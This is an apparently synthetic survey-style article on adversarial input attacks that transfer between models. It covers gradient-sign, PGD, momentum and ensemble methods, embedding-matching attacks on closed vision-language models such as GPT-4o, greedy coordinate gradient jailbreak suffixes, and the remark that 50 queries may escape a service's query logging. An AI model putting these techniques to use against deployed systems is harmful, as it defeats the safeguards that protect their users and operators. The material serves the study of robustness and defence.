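# Input attacks that transfer across many deployed AI models and devices

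## What is an inference-time input attack, and when does it transfer?

An input attack is an attempt to make a finished AI model give a wrong or forbidden output by changing only what the model receives, such as the pixels of a picture, the words of a prompt, or the sound that reaches a microphone. The attacker does not break into the machine or touch its software. By 2004 spammers were doing this to email filters, padding their messages with innocent words until the messages got through.

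A model can be written as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers the model learns. During training, an algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the model's errors on many examples. The developer then ships the model with θ fixed, and users supply the inputs. This second phase is called inference, or "test time" in older papers. An input attack changes x during inference. Changing θ instead, by planting bad training examples or altering the stored weights, is a parameter attack and requires a different kind of access.

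Models make plenty of mistakes without any attacker, so the formal definition starts from an input x that the model handles correctly. An adversarial example is a second input x′ that satisfies two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x′; θ) ≠ f(x; θ)

The first condition limits the size of the change to ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. For images, the double bars usually mean the largest change to any single pixel value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such attacks, sets ε at 16/255, so no colour value moves by more than 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The budget stands in for the attacker's usual goal, which is that a person looking at the altered image still recognises it and suspects nothing.

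The second condition describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must meet a stricter condition, f(x′; θ) = t, where t is a wrong label the attacker chooses in advance. For example, a targeted attack might have to make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, rather than as anything other than a stop sign.

### A worked example

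A classifier might have three inputs with weights (2, −1, 1). It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a score. It outputs "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" if it is below. For the input (1, 1, 0.5), the score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the classifier outputs "yes" by a fairly wide margin.

Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.5. The first and third weights are positive and the second is negative, so the attacker lowers the score by decreasing the first and third coordinates and increasing the second. The new input is (0.5, 1.5, 0), and its score is 1 − 1.5 + 0 = −0.5, which changes the answer to no. The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.5 × 4 = 2. Since the original score was 1.5, any ε above 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 would have been enough.

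The attacker used the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how fast the score changes as each coordinate changes. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every input. A neural network has no single weight per pixel, and its slopes differ between images, but backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing slopes during training, can also compute them for the input. The attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to increase the error, whereas the developer in training keeps x fixed and changes θ to reduce it.

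Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, boiled this down to one line, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the error that training tries to reduce, y is the correct label, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.25, this single step made a simple linear classifier get 99.9% of the altered digits wrong and a stronger neural network get 89.4% wrong.

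Small changes can do so much damage because their effects add up. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the attack moves the score by ε × m × n. This shift grows with n even though the budget per pixel stays the same, and even a tiny 28 × 28 digit image has 784 inputs. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out. With equal-sized weights, pushing each of 784 pixels up or down at random typically shifts the score by about √784 = 28 times the effect of changing one pixel, while the attack shifts it by 784 times that effect. In the three-number example, only one of the eight ways to move every coordinate by 0.5 flips the answer. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a change that a person can hardly see.

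### What attackers are after

Misrecognition is the oldest of the three aims that matter here, and it fits the definition above best. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy, classifies it as "evasion". Its examples include stop signs that vision systems labelled as speed limit signs, and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

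The other two aims emerged with language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce answers its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is normally the person typing. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, email or document for the user's AI assistant to read and follow, and the user may never see them.

The ε in the definition is hard to apply to text, because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts and a jailbreak prompt does not have to resemble a harmless original. Measuring success also takes more than comparing two labels, since someone has to judge whether the answer did what the attacker wanted. The distinction between the input x and the weights θ still holds, because a successful jailbreak or injection does not change the weights.

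### How researchers noticed transfer

The attack on the three-number classifier was white-box because it used the model's weights. Many deployed models run on a company's servers, where outsiders can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect θ. An attack on such a model is black-box. The attacker can build the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then try it on the target model. If it works there too, the attack has transferred.

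There was no obvious reason to expect a precise pattern computed from one model's slopes to fool another model, since it might exploit an accident of one training run. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether it would in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. They split a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. For one network, they computed the smallest changes they could find that would make it fail on every test image, then fed the altered images to the others.

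A second network of the same design, trained on the other half of the data, got 5.9% of the altered inputs wrong. Random noise of the same strength caused an error rate of 2.4%, so the effect was small. The researchers then kept the direction of each change but raised its average strength from about 0.06 to 0.1. The second network's error rate rose to 43%, while equally strong noise still caused only 2.7%. For a network of a different design, trained on the same half of the data as the first network, the error rate rose from 26.2% to 98%.

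The jump makes sense because the smallest successful change stops just past the point where the surrogate switches its answer, and a second model that draws the line slightly elsewhere will still get the input right. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) made the same point and advised attackers to aim for inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

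They studied malware detection in PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removal might break the file. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector could almost always evade it by adding five to ten keywords. The researchers then tested an attacker without that knowledge, who trained a surrogate on just 100 files labeled by the real detector, a fifth as many as the detector had learned from. The evasion rate dropped only slightly. Two groups working on different problems therefore had evidence of transfer in the same year.

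### Universal attacks, transfer and replication

People often confuse three separate claims about how widely an attack works, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A universal attack is one change that works on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that changes a classifier's label when added to most natural images. Against VGG-19, a well-known image classifier, they found a faint pattern that changed the label of 77.8% of 50,000 photographs. An attacker can add such a pattern to new photographs without computing a new one each time, but it may not work against a different classifier.

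An attack transfers when the same input works against different models. The two properties can occur together. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested transfer separately and found that their VGG-19 pattern changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on five other networks. Their GoogLeNet pattern changed 78.9% of labels on GoogLeNet itself but only 39.2% to 46.2% on other networks.

Replication is the simplest of the three. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a customer who buys a product, probes that copy perhaps 10,000 times until some input fools it, and then presents the input to another customer's copy. In the paper's example, the attacker uses their own car to develop a doctored road sign, then leaves it where the victim will drive past. If both cars run the same model, an input that fools one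 also fools the other, because the same input x and the same weights θ give the same output. In practice, the second car's camera will see the sign from another angle and in different light, so its x will differ slightly. As the copies' weights start to differ, replication gradually becomes transfer, and success is no longer certain but is measured as a rate.

### Counting transfers

That success rate needs a careful definition. The transfer rate is the share of inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the target:

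transfer rate = (inputs that fool both models) / (inputs that fool the surrogate)

Many papers use the same name for a different measure. They take all the altered inputs, including those that failed on the surrogate, and report the share that the target gets wrong. Wang and colleagues define their measure this way. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, similarly describes transferability in terms of the attack success rate on the target.

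An attack's success rate on a target model can differ greatly from its transfer rate, the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the one-step gradient sign attack fooled ResNet-50, the surrogate it was built on, with 492 of 1,000 images. Surprisingly, it fooled VGG-16, a model it was not built on, with 546. The number of images that fooled both could be anything from 38 to 492, so the published figures only show that the transfer rate is between about 8% and 100%.

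The problem nearly disappears when the attack almost always works on the surrogate. An iterated version of the same attack fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, with 99.6% of the images and the target, VGG-16, with 36.5%, and the same arithmetic puts the transfer rate between 36.2% and 36.6%. The 2013 digit experiments also avoid the problem, because every minimally altered image in them had fooled its source model. The plain success rate on the target is useful for measuring how often the attacker gets through, but it is weaker evidence of what the two models have in common. It can also include inputs that the target would have got wrong without an attack.

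### The first attacks on remote services

Szegedy and colleagues trained all their networks themselves. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to use transfer against models that ran on someone else's servers. The attacker knew nothing about the model's design, weights or training data, and could only submit an image and read the label it received.

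The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for customers online. The researchers drew about 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the service label them, and trained a surrogate on the labels. They then made a new image from each existing one by shifting it in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, because labels for such images are the most useful for finding where the target switches from one answer to another. They had the service label the new images, retrained the surrogate, and repeated the process. Six rounds of doubling produced 6,400 images. They then ran the gradient sign method on the surrogate and sent the results to MetaMind.

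The surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, yet the MetaMind model misclassified 78.72% of the altered images made with it. A second surrogate, which started from 150 digits from a standard test set, raised that rate to 84.24%. With simpler surrogates and only 800 queries per model, the same approach produced misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

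These numbers are misclassification rates over 10,000 altered images, and the Amazon model already got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong. The budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly a third of the way from black to white, which leaves a digit legible but would be obvious in a photograph. The researchers had also created the target models themselves, by uploading the digit data to their own accounts and letting each service train on it automatically. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that Google's Prediction API, which was attacked in 2016, was meant for training on a customer's own data, whereas Google's Cloud Vision came already trained on large amounts of Google's data. The 2016 attacks showed that hiding a model's design and weights does not protect it, but not that a ready-made commercial product would be as easy to fool.

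Defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a model's slopes, stopped the gradient sign attack when the researchers computed it on the defended model itself, but inputs from an undefended surrogate still fooled the model. The defence had made the weakness harder to find using the defended model, without removing it. Training a digit model on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.3 worked much better in a local test, where only 1.31% of the surrogate's inputs at that budget succeeded.

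Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow followed up in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) by testing the idea across quite different kinds of model, again on digits. A decision tree, which classifies by a chain of yes-or-no tests, misclassified between 47% and 89% of inputs, depending on which kind of model they had been built for. A deep neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying 38% of the inputs built for a neural network and far fewer of those built for other kinds of model, in one case less than 1%.

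## How is an input built on one model so that it fools another?

Most transfer attacks still follow the method that Papernot and colleagues used in 2016. The attacker obtains a surrogate model, searches for an input that fools it, and sends that input to the target. Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogate on the target's answers, but an attacker today can usually download one, because capable image models are free online and the surrogate need not resemble the target closely. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, requires only that both models solve the same task. Most later research has focused on the search.

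### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method spends its whole budget ε in a single step. The iterated version takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, θ stands for the surrogate's weights, y is the correct label and J is the error the attacker wants to raise. The step size α is usually ε divided by the number of steps. Π (capital pi) is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Researchers call this method the iterative fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent (PGD). For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

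Taking several small steps instead of one large one can help against a neural network, because its slopes change as the image changes and a single large step can overshoot. It would not help on the three-number classifier from the previous section, whose slopes are constant, so ten steps of 0.05 end at the same point as one step of 0.5.

### Why a plain attack overfits

Building the attack in many small steps makes it much stronger on the surrogate but weaker on other models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but lowered it from 11.9% to 7.5% on a vision transformer, a design that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) also reports that, for models that label every pixel of an image,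 better optimisation on the surrogate did not reliably improve transfer.

A long search on the surrogate overfits to it. The surrogate's gradient mixes directions that would also work against other models with directions that exploit quirks of that one network. The search follows both, but exploiting the quirks doesn't help fool other models.

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) exposed the surrogate's quirks by optimising perturbations on the average of all the pictures in a dataset, a blur that shows nothing recognisable, then adding them to real photographs. Their surrogate was a version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The altered photographs still fooled it, but the perturbations lost much more of their effect on models with a different design than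 on a close relative of the surrogate. Part of what the optimisation finds therefore has little to do with the photograph.

One attack computes a gradient from a blurred copy of the picture and subtracts its share from the main gradient at every step. It was tested on finding the right caption for a picture, using CLIP to build inputs that would fool ALBEF, a model that combines image and text more tightly. Plain PGD succeeded in 3.3% of cases and the best earlier method in 51.8%. The new attack, which also swaps one word of the caption, succeeded in 61.5%.

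### Momentum, transformations and ensembles

One standard remedy is momentum. Instead of following the latest gradient alone, the attacker keeps a running total g:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The factor μ (mu) sets how much of the old total carries over to each step. Dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops any one step from dominating. A pixel whose slope keeps the same sign builds up a large total, while one whose slope flips back and forth builds up little. The method assumes that the persistent slopes are the ones other models share.

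Later methods also average the gradient over points near the current image, or look for a region where the error is high throughout. If an altered image sits on a narrow peak of error, another model whose peak is slightly shifted will get it right. An image in a broad region of high error is more likely to fool both models.

A second remedy is to transform the image at random before computing each gradient, for example by resizing it and padding it with a border. The attacker then maximises the average of J(θ, r(x′), y) over many such transformations r. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters fails once the picture moves, so the search drops it. Developers similarly train models on shifted and cropped photographs to stop them from memorising their examples. Wang and colleagues found that transforming parts of the image separately, for example by shuffling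 and rotating blocks of it, helps more than transforming the whole.

Ensembles attack the problem most directly. The attacker optimises one image against K surrogates at once, usually on their average error:

(1/K) · Σₖ J(θₖ, x′, y)

An attack optimized against the average of several surrogate models gains little from exploiting a quirk of one. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the plain ensemble attack used four convolutional networks (an older design that scans an image with small filters) as surrogates and fooled four unseen vision transformers 54% of the time on average. The momentum attack, with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, fooled them 23% of the time.

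Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, pushed the number of surrogates to 64. They treated surrogates as training data, with the unseen target as the test. In targeted attacks on 100 images at ε = 8/255, the success rate followed a simple rule:

success rate = a · log K + C

Each doubling of K, the number of surrogates, adds about the same number of percentage points to the attack's success rate, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 raises it about as much as going from one to two. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the rate can't exceed 100%. The constants a and C vary with the target model and the label the attacker wants.

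With 30 surrogates, the search stalled under plain averaging because the gradients pointed in such different directions that they nearly cancelled. Liu and colleagues switched to a method that favours directions on which the surrogates agree. In Wang and colleagues' untargeted test with four surrogates, that method did worse than plain averaging on the four transformers, at 40% against 54%. The method may be worth using only with a large ensemble or a targeted attack.

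### What a fair comparison finds

Papers that propose an attack tend to compare it with weak alternatives. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) put more than 30 methods into one framework, and Wang and colleagues have since covered over a hundred. They used the same 1,000 images and perturbation limit of 16/255 for every method, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent. Its averages exclude ResNet-50, unlike the published averages.

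| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | Seven other undefended models, average | Vision transformer (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2 | 28.5 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 19.6 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 34.3 | 14.5 |
| Momentum, random resizing and padding | 98.7 | 50.9 | 27.5 |
| Momentum, shuffled and rotated blocks | 99.0 | 84.5 | 54.3 |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3 | 86.7 | 68.4 |
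| Many combined random transformations (OPS) | 99.8 | 96.5 | 90.6 |

An attack's success on the surrogate is almost useless for predicting how well it will transfer. Nearly all of these attacks do about equally well on the surrogate, but their average success on unseen models ranges from about 20% to 96%.

The benchmark also showed that several newer methods do worse than older ones under equal conditions. Some papers on image transformations had compared their methods only with ones that use no transformations, which are easier to beat. Others tested images at a higher precision than PNG or JPEG files can store, although a real attacker usually has to save the image in one of those formats first.

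Even under equal conditions, the attacks needed different amounts of computation. Many of the strongest compute gradients on a batch of altered copies of the input at every step, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation this takes.

The results against defended models also need careful interpretation. An adversarially trained model (one trained on adversarial examples) misclassified about 40% of images under even the weakest attacks, but it would probably have misclassified most of those anyway. OPS raised the error rate to 60.9%.

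Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. One method made the surrogate give the attacker's chosen label every time, but the vision transformer gave that label only 0.9% of the time. The method that did best on undefended models, which learns combinations of transformations during the attack, succeeded 41.5% of the time on that transformer but less than 3% of the time on four of the five defences. OPS succeeded 36% to 70% of the time against the defences but only 13% of the time on the transformer.

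### Surrogates hardened against attack

In December 2025, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa reported in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarially trained models make better surrogates than normally trained ones, even though an adversarially trained model's gradients might seem to offer the attacker less to exploit. They took 36 network designs, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. From these they chose eight surrogates and sixteen larger targets, and attacked 2,000 photographs with a momentum method at ε = 16/255.

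Images built on adversarially trained surrogates fooled both kinds of target more often than images built on normally trained ones. Normally trained targets were 32.9% accurate on images from normally trained surrogates and 26.6% accurate on images from adversarially trained surrogates. For adversarially trained targets, the figures were 48.1% and 13.2%. Because the targets were the same in both cases, the lower accuracy of adversarially trained models on ordinary images cannot explain this 35-point gap.

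*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025), a larger comparison published a month earlier with nine attacks and 181 models, supports only half of this. Against defended models trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, attacks built on undefended surrogates raised the error rate by 1.7 points on average, and those built on the best defended surrogate raised it by 4.4. Against undefended models, undefended surrogates raised the error rate by 33.2 points and defended ones by at most 8.2. These results suggest that an attacker should use a defended surrogate against a defended target and an undefended surrogate against an undefended one.

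The disagreement may come from how strongly the surrogates were hardened. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that attacks transfer better from surrogates trained against small perturbations than from normally trained ones, but that the benefit shrinks and then reverses as the training perturbations get larger. They attribute this to two opposing effects of adversarial training. It makes the model smoother, so its gradient changes less from one point to the next, which helps transfer, but it also turns the gradient away from those of normally trained models, which hurts transfer.

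Awad and colleagues trained with a budget of 2/255. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from a public collection that tests ImageNet models at 4/255, and they also attacked at 4/255. No experiment has varied training strength and attack budget together across this many models, so the explanation is plausible but not settled. The two large studies agree that an attacker who knows the target is hardened should use a hardened surrogate. For an ordinary target, a lightly hardened surrogate is worth trying, but a heavily hardened one probably is not.

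### Aiming at an embedding

A vision-language model takes a picture and answers in free text, so the attacker has no fixed list of labels to choose from. The usual solution is to aim at the embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents the picture internally. The attacker picks a second picture showing what the model should "see" and pulls the embedding of the first towards it:

minimise Σⱼ Wⱼ · L( fⱼ(x′), fⱼ(x_target) )  subject to  ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

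Each fⱼ is a surrogate encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into an embedding. L measures how far apart two embeddings are, often by the angle between them, and Wⱼ is the weight of encoder j. If x shows a dog and x_target shows a bus, the search moves the picture's embeddings towards those of the bus while keeping the picture looking like the dog. The attacker does not need the target model's wording or its answers.

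In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used this objective with three CLIP encoders, 300 momentum steps and ε at 16/255. They tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on 15 vision-language models. Each model described both the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o scored how similar the descriptions were. An attack counted as successful if the score passed 0.5.

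Much of the recent work concerns what to match. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, argue that a single embedding for the whole picture misses detail, so they also match features of its parts. Yuan and colleagues add a filter that weakens the gradient's finest-grained patterns, which they think contain most of the surrogate's quirks. The approach works on commercial systems even without such refinements. Liu and colleagues report more than 90% success on GPT-4o with an ensemble of CLIP encoders.

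### One perturbation for many inputs

For a universal attack, the attacker looks for a single perturbation v, no larger than ε, that makes f(x + v) differ from f(x) for most images x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built theirs by going through a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current v already changed. For each of the others, they computed the smallest extra change that would push the image across the decision boundary, added it to v, and projected the result back to within ε. They repeated the whole pass until v fooled the model on a large enough share of the set. An attacker can also take ordinary gradient steps on the average error over many images, which is like an ensemble attack that uses many images instead of many models.

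*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) combines both ideas in an attack that aims for a label the attacker chooses. The attacker has only the names of the target classifier's labels, not the classifier or its training images. CLIP can compare an image with any text, so the attacker uses it as a substitute classifier by matching images against those names. The attacker then runs the search over a public set of images, applying strong random transformations to each.

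### When the steps are discrete

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, because a language model reads a prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Early attacks on text classifiers ranked the words by importance and replaced the most important ones with synonyms, one at a time. Wang and colleagues note that such searches often get stuck where no single further swap improves the attack, and that the results transferred poorly.

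Greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm published in 2023, uses the gradient as a rough guide instead. The attacker adds a string of filler tokens to a request and defines an error that falls as the wanted reply becomes more likely. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every position in the string. This gives an estimate, for each token in the vocabulary, of how much the error would fall if that token went there.
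2. Keep a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position.
3. Draw a random batch of single swaps from the shortlists and run the surrogate on each to measure the true error.
4. Keep the best string and start again.

The third step is necessary because slopes poorly predict the effect of replacing a whole token. The shortlist is needed because 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens give a million possible swaps in every round, far too many to test. The method is called greedy coordinate gradient because it uses slopes to change one coordinate at a time, greedily taking the best swap it has found. To make the string universal and more likely to transfer, the attacker adds up the error over several requests and several surrogates. According to Wang and colleagues, transfer between language models depends on how much their designs and word embeddings have in common.

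Bytes in a file pose the same kind of problem, with only 256 possible values per position. Keeping the file working is harder, because changing an arbitrary byte in a program will often break it. The search therefore has to stay in places that do not affect how the program runs. Biggio and colleagues worked under a similar limit when they added keywords to PDF files but never removed any.

### What it costs, and why attackers also query

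The main computational work is calculating gradients. One gradient-sign step needs one gradient per image, while ten steps against four surrogates, with twenty transformed copies at each step, need 800. Memory use also grows with the number of surrogates, because they must all be loaded on the graphics card at once. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), a plain ensemble of four surrogates reached an average success rate of 45.2% over eight targets, using 5.4 minutes and 18.4 gigabytes. A variant that used only two of the four at each step reached 44.4% in 3.1 minutes with 11.2 gigabytes.

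In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) trained one small network to imitate two larger ones and used it as the surrogate. On a laptop graphics card, it produced 10,000 altered images in 33 seconds, excluding training time, while the two larger networks together took 200 seconds. The small network's images fooled a third network 95% of the time, compared with 96% for the pair's. The test used only one target network and images of 32 × 32 pixels, with a fairly generous limit on how much each image could be altered.

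An attacker using a pure transfer attack can't be certain it will work until they try it on the target, no matter how much computing time they use to prepare it. With even a handful of queries to the target, the attacker can test several candidates and keep the one that succeeds. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) distinguishes attacks that use the target's scores, which show whether a change has brought the image closer to success, from attacks that use only the final label and have to search along the boundary where it changes.

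Combining the two approaches works well. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the attacker builds an image on up to 20 surrogates, sends it to the target, and uses the returned scores to adjust how much each surrogate counts in the next attempt. Targeted attacks reached a 96% success rate within 50 queries. Papernot and colleagues needed 6,400 labelled images to train their surrogate for MetaMind. A service that limits or logs queries has a fair chance of noticing that many queries, but could much more easily miss 50.

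## Why do separately trained models fail on the same input?

The most direct explanation is that separately trained models respond to small input changes in similar ways. If brightening a patch of a photograph lowers one classifier's confidence that the photograph shows a dog, it often lowers another's too. Researchers call this gradient alignment. It explains much of the evidence, but not why two networks that started from different random weights respond alike.

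### Three linear models

The surrogate in the first section's example has weights (2, −1, 1). An attack with ε = 0.5 changes the input from (1, 1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.5, 0) and flips the surrogate's output from yes to no. Suppose two other developers have each trained a classifier for the same task, and both classifiers also output yes for the original input.

| Model | Weights | Score before | Score after | Fooled? |
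|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (2, −1, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Second model | (1.5, −1, 0.5) | 0.75 | −0.75 | Yes |
| Third model | (2, −0.5, −0.5) | 1.25 | 0.25 | No |

Let w stand for the surrogate's weights and v for the target's. The attack moves coordinate i by −ε · sign(wᵢ), which changes the target's score by −ε · vᵢ · sign(wᵢ). Adding up the coordinates gives

drop in the target's score = ε · Σᵢ vᵢ · sign(wᵢ)

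The target fails if this drop is larger than its margin, which here is its score on the original input. The second model's weights have the same signs as the surrogate's, so its score drops by 0.5 × (1.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, twice its margin of 0.75. The third model's last weight has the opposite sign from the surrogate's, so lowering that coordinate reduces the surrogate's score but raises the third model's. The third model's total drop is therefore only 0.5 × (2 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 1, less than its margin of 1.25.

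The third model is still not robust, because an attack built on its own weights would lower its score by 1.5 and fool it. Even the surrogate's attack would fool it at any ε above 0.625. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) similarly warns that a low transfer rate in real systems may only mean that the surrogate and the target are a poor match. The second model fails at any ε above 0.25, whereas the surrogate fails only above 0.375. A target with a thin margin can therefore be easier to fool than the model the attack was built on, which may be why the one-step attack in the benchmark fooled VGG-16 more often than its own surrogate.

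An attack on inputs with many pixels can transfer even between models that agree only loosely. Suppose two linear models each have 784 equal-sized weights, one per pixel, and agree on the sign of 60% of them. An attack built on one model then shifts the other's score by (0.6 − 0.4) × 784, or about 157 times the effect of one pixel. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by 28 times that effect.

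### Gradient alignment in trained models

For small changes to a neural network's input, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what follows when the attacker has a budget ε for the overall length of the perturbation, rather than for each pixel. The best step then follows the surrogate's gradient, and the target's error rises by about

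ε · ‖g_target‖ · cos(angle between g_surrogate and g_target)

where g is the gradient of each model's error with respect to the input. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. An attacker who knew the target's weights could raise its error by ε · ‖g_target‖, so the cosine is the share of the white-box damage that survives the transfer. For the second and third linear models, it is 0.98 and 0.77. The other factor, the length of the target's gradient, has nothing to do with the surrogate.

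Demontis and colleagues tested how attacks transfer between classifiers of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained surrogates, the models used to craft the attacks, and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images, using several kinds of classifier, each in a simple and a complex version. The better a surrogate's gradients lined up with the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to a white-box attack, which is crafted on the target itself. Simple surrogates worked better on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. A complex model's error surface has more narrow peaks that other models don't share, and it varies more with the training set. Among targets of the same kind, the complex ones had larger gradients and were easier to fool. Tests on Android malware gave largely the same results.

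The formula assumes the error changes linearly over the whole perturbation, which is reasonable for small changes or smooth models. The experiments used small classifiers choosing between two answers. The formula also can't explain transfer to random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient to align. Small perturbations built on most of the other models still fooled them on the digits. One tree separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

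Alignment between two models also varies with the attack. In the study of deepfake detectors, one attack transferred best between detectors with the same underlying network design, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another attack. The study did not measure gradients directly, but its results suggest that different attacks exploit different weaknesses in the same two models.

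### How many directions do models share?

Transfer would be fragile if two models shared only one exact direction that fooled them both. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many perpendicular directions would fool a model on the same image. A step along the gradient often changes the model's output more than is needed to fool it, so less efficient steps can also work. If a fraction α of the gradient step's effect is enough, up to 1/α² perpendicular directions will work, or 25 when α is one fifth.

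On handwritten digits, they found about 44 such directions per image for a simple neural network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. The two networks therefore shared a whole region of inputs that fooled them.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image had to move before each model changed its answer. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either of them. This held even in random directions and toward a real image from another class. Adversarial training widened the average gap in the attack direction from 0.32 to 0.63. But the source model's boundary was 1.64 from the image, so a perturbation of length 5 could easily cross both boundaries, which is why attackers are advised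 to overshoot.

Another test used no surrogate model. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in the dataset, then shifted each digit in the direction from its own average to the other. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, and a neural network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network was less affected, with 76% accuracy. Since this direction was computed from the data alone, at least part of the weakness the models share must come from the data.

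The evidence for a large shared region is weaker for more modern networks. For two convolutional networks, Tramèr and colleagues found about 15 directions that fooled the first and only about two that also fooled the second. *PubDef* (2023) later looked for a small shared space among 264 altered versions of each of three colour photographs, and reported some evidence of such a space for attacks built on robustly trained models.

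Tramèr and colleagues also built a case where attacks don't transfer. They marked two central pixels in every image of a 3 or a 7, giving the pixels opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and tell the digits apart every time. Before the change, attacks had transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but neither model's attack worked on the other, even though both were accurate and trained on the same images.

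### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a reason for the alignment. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an input into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label y, written as +1 or −1:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

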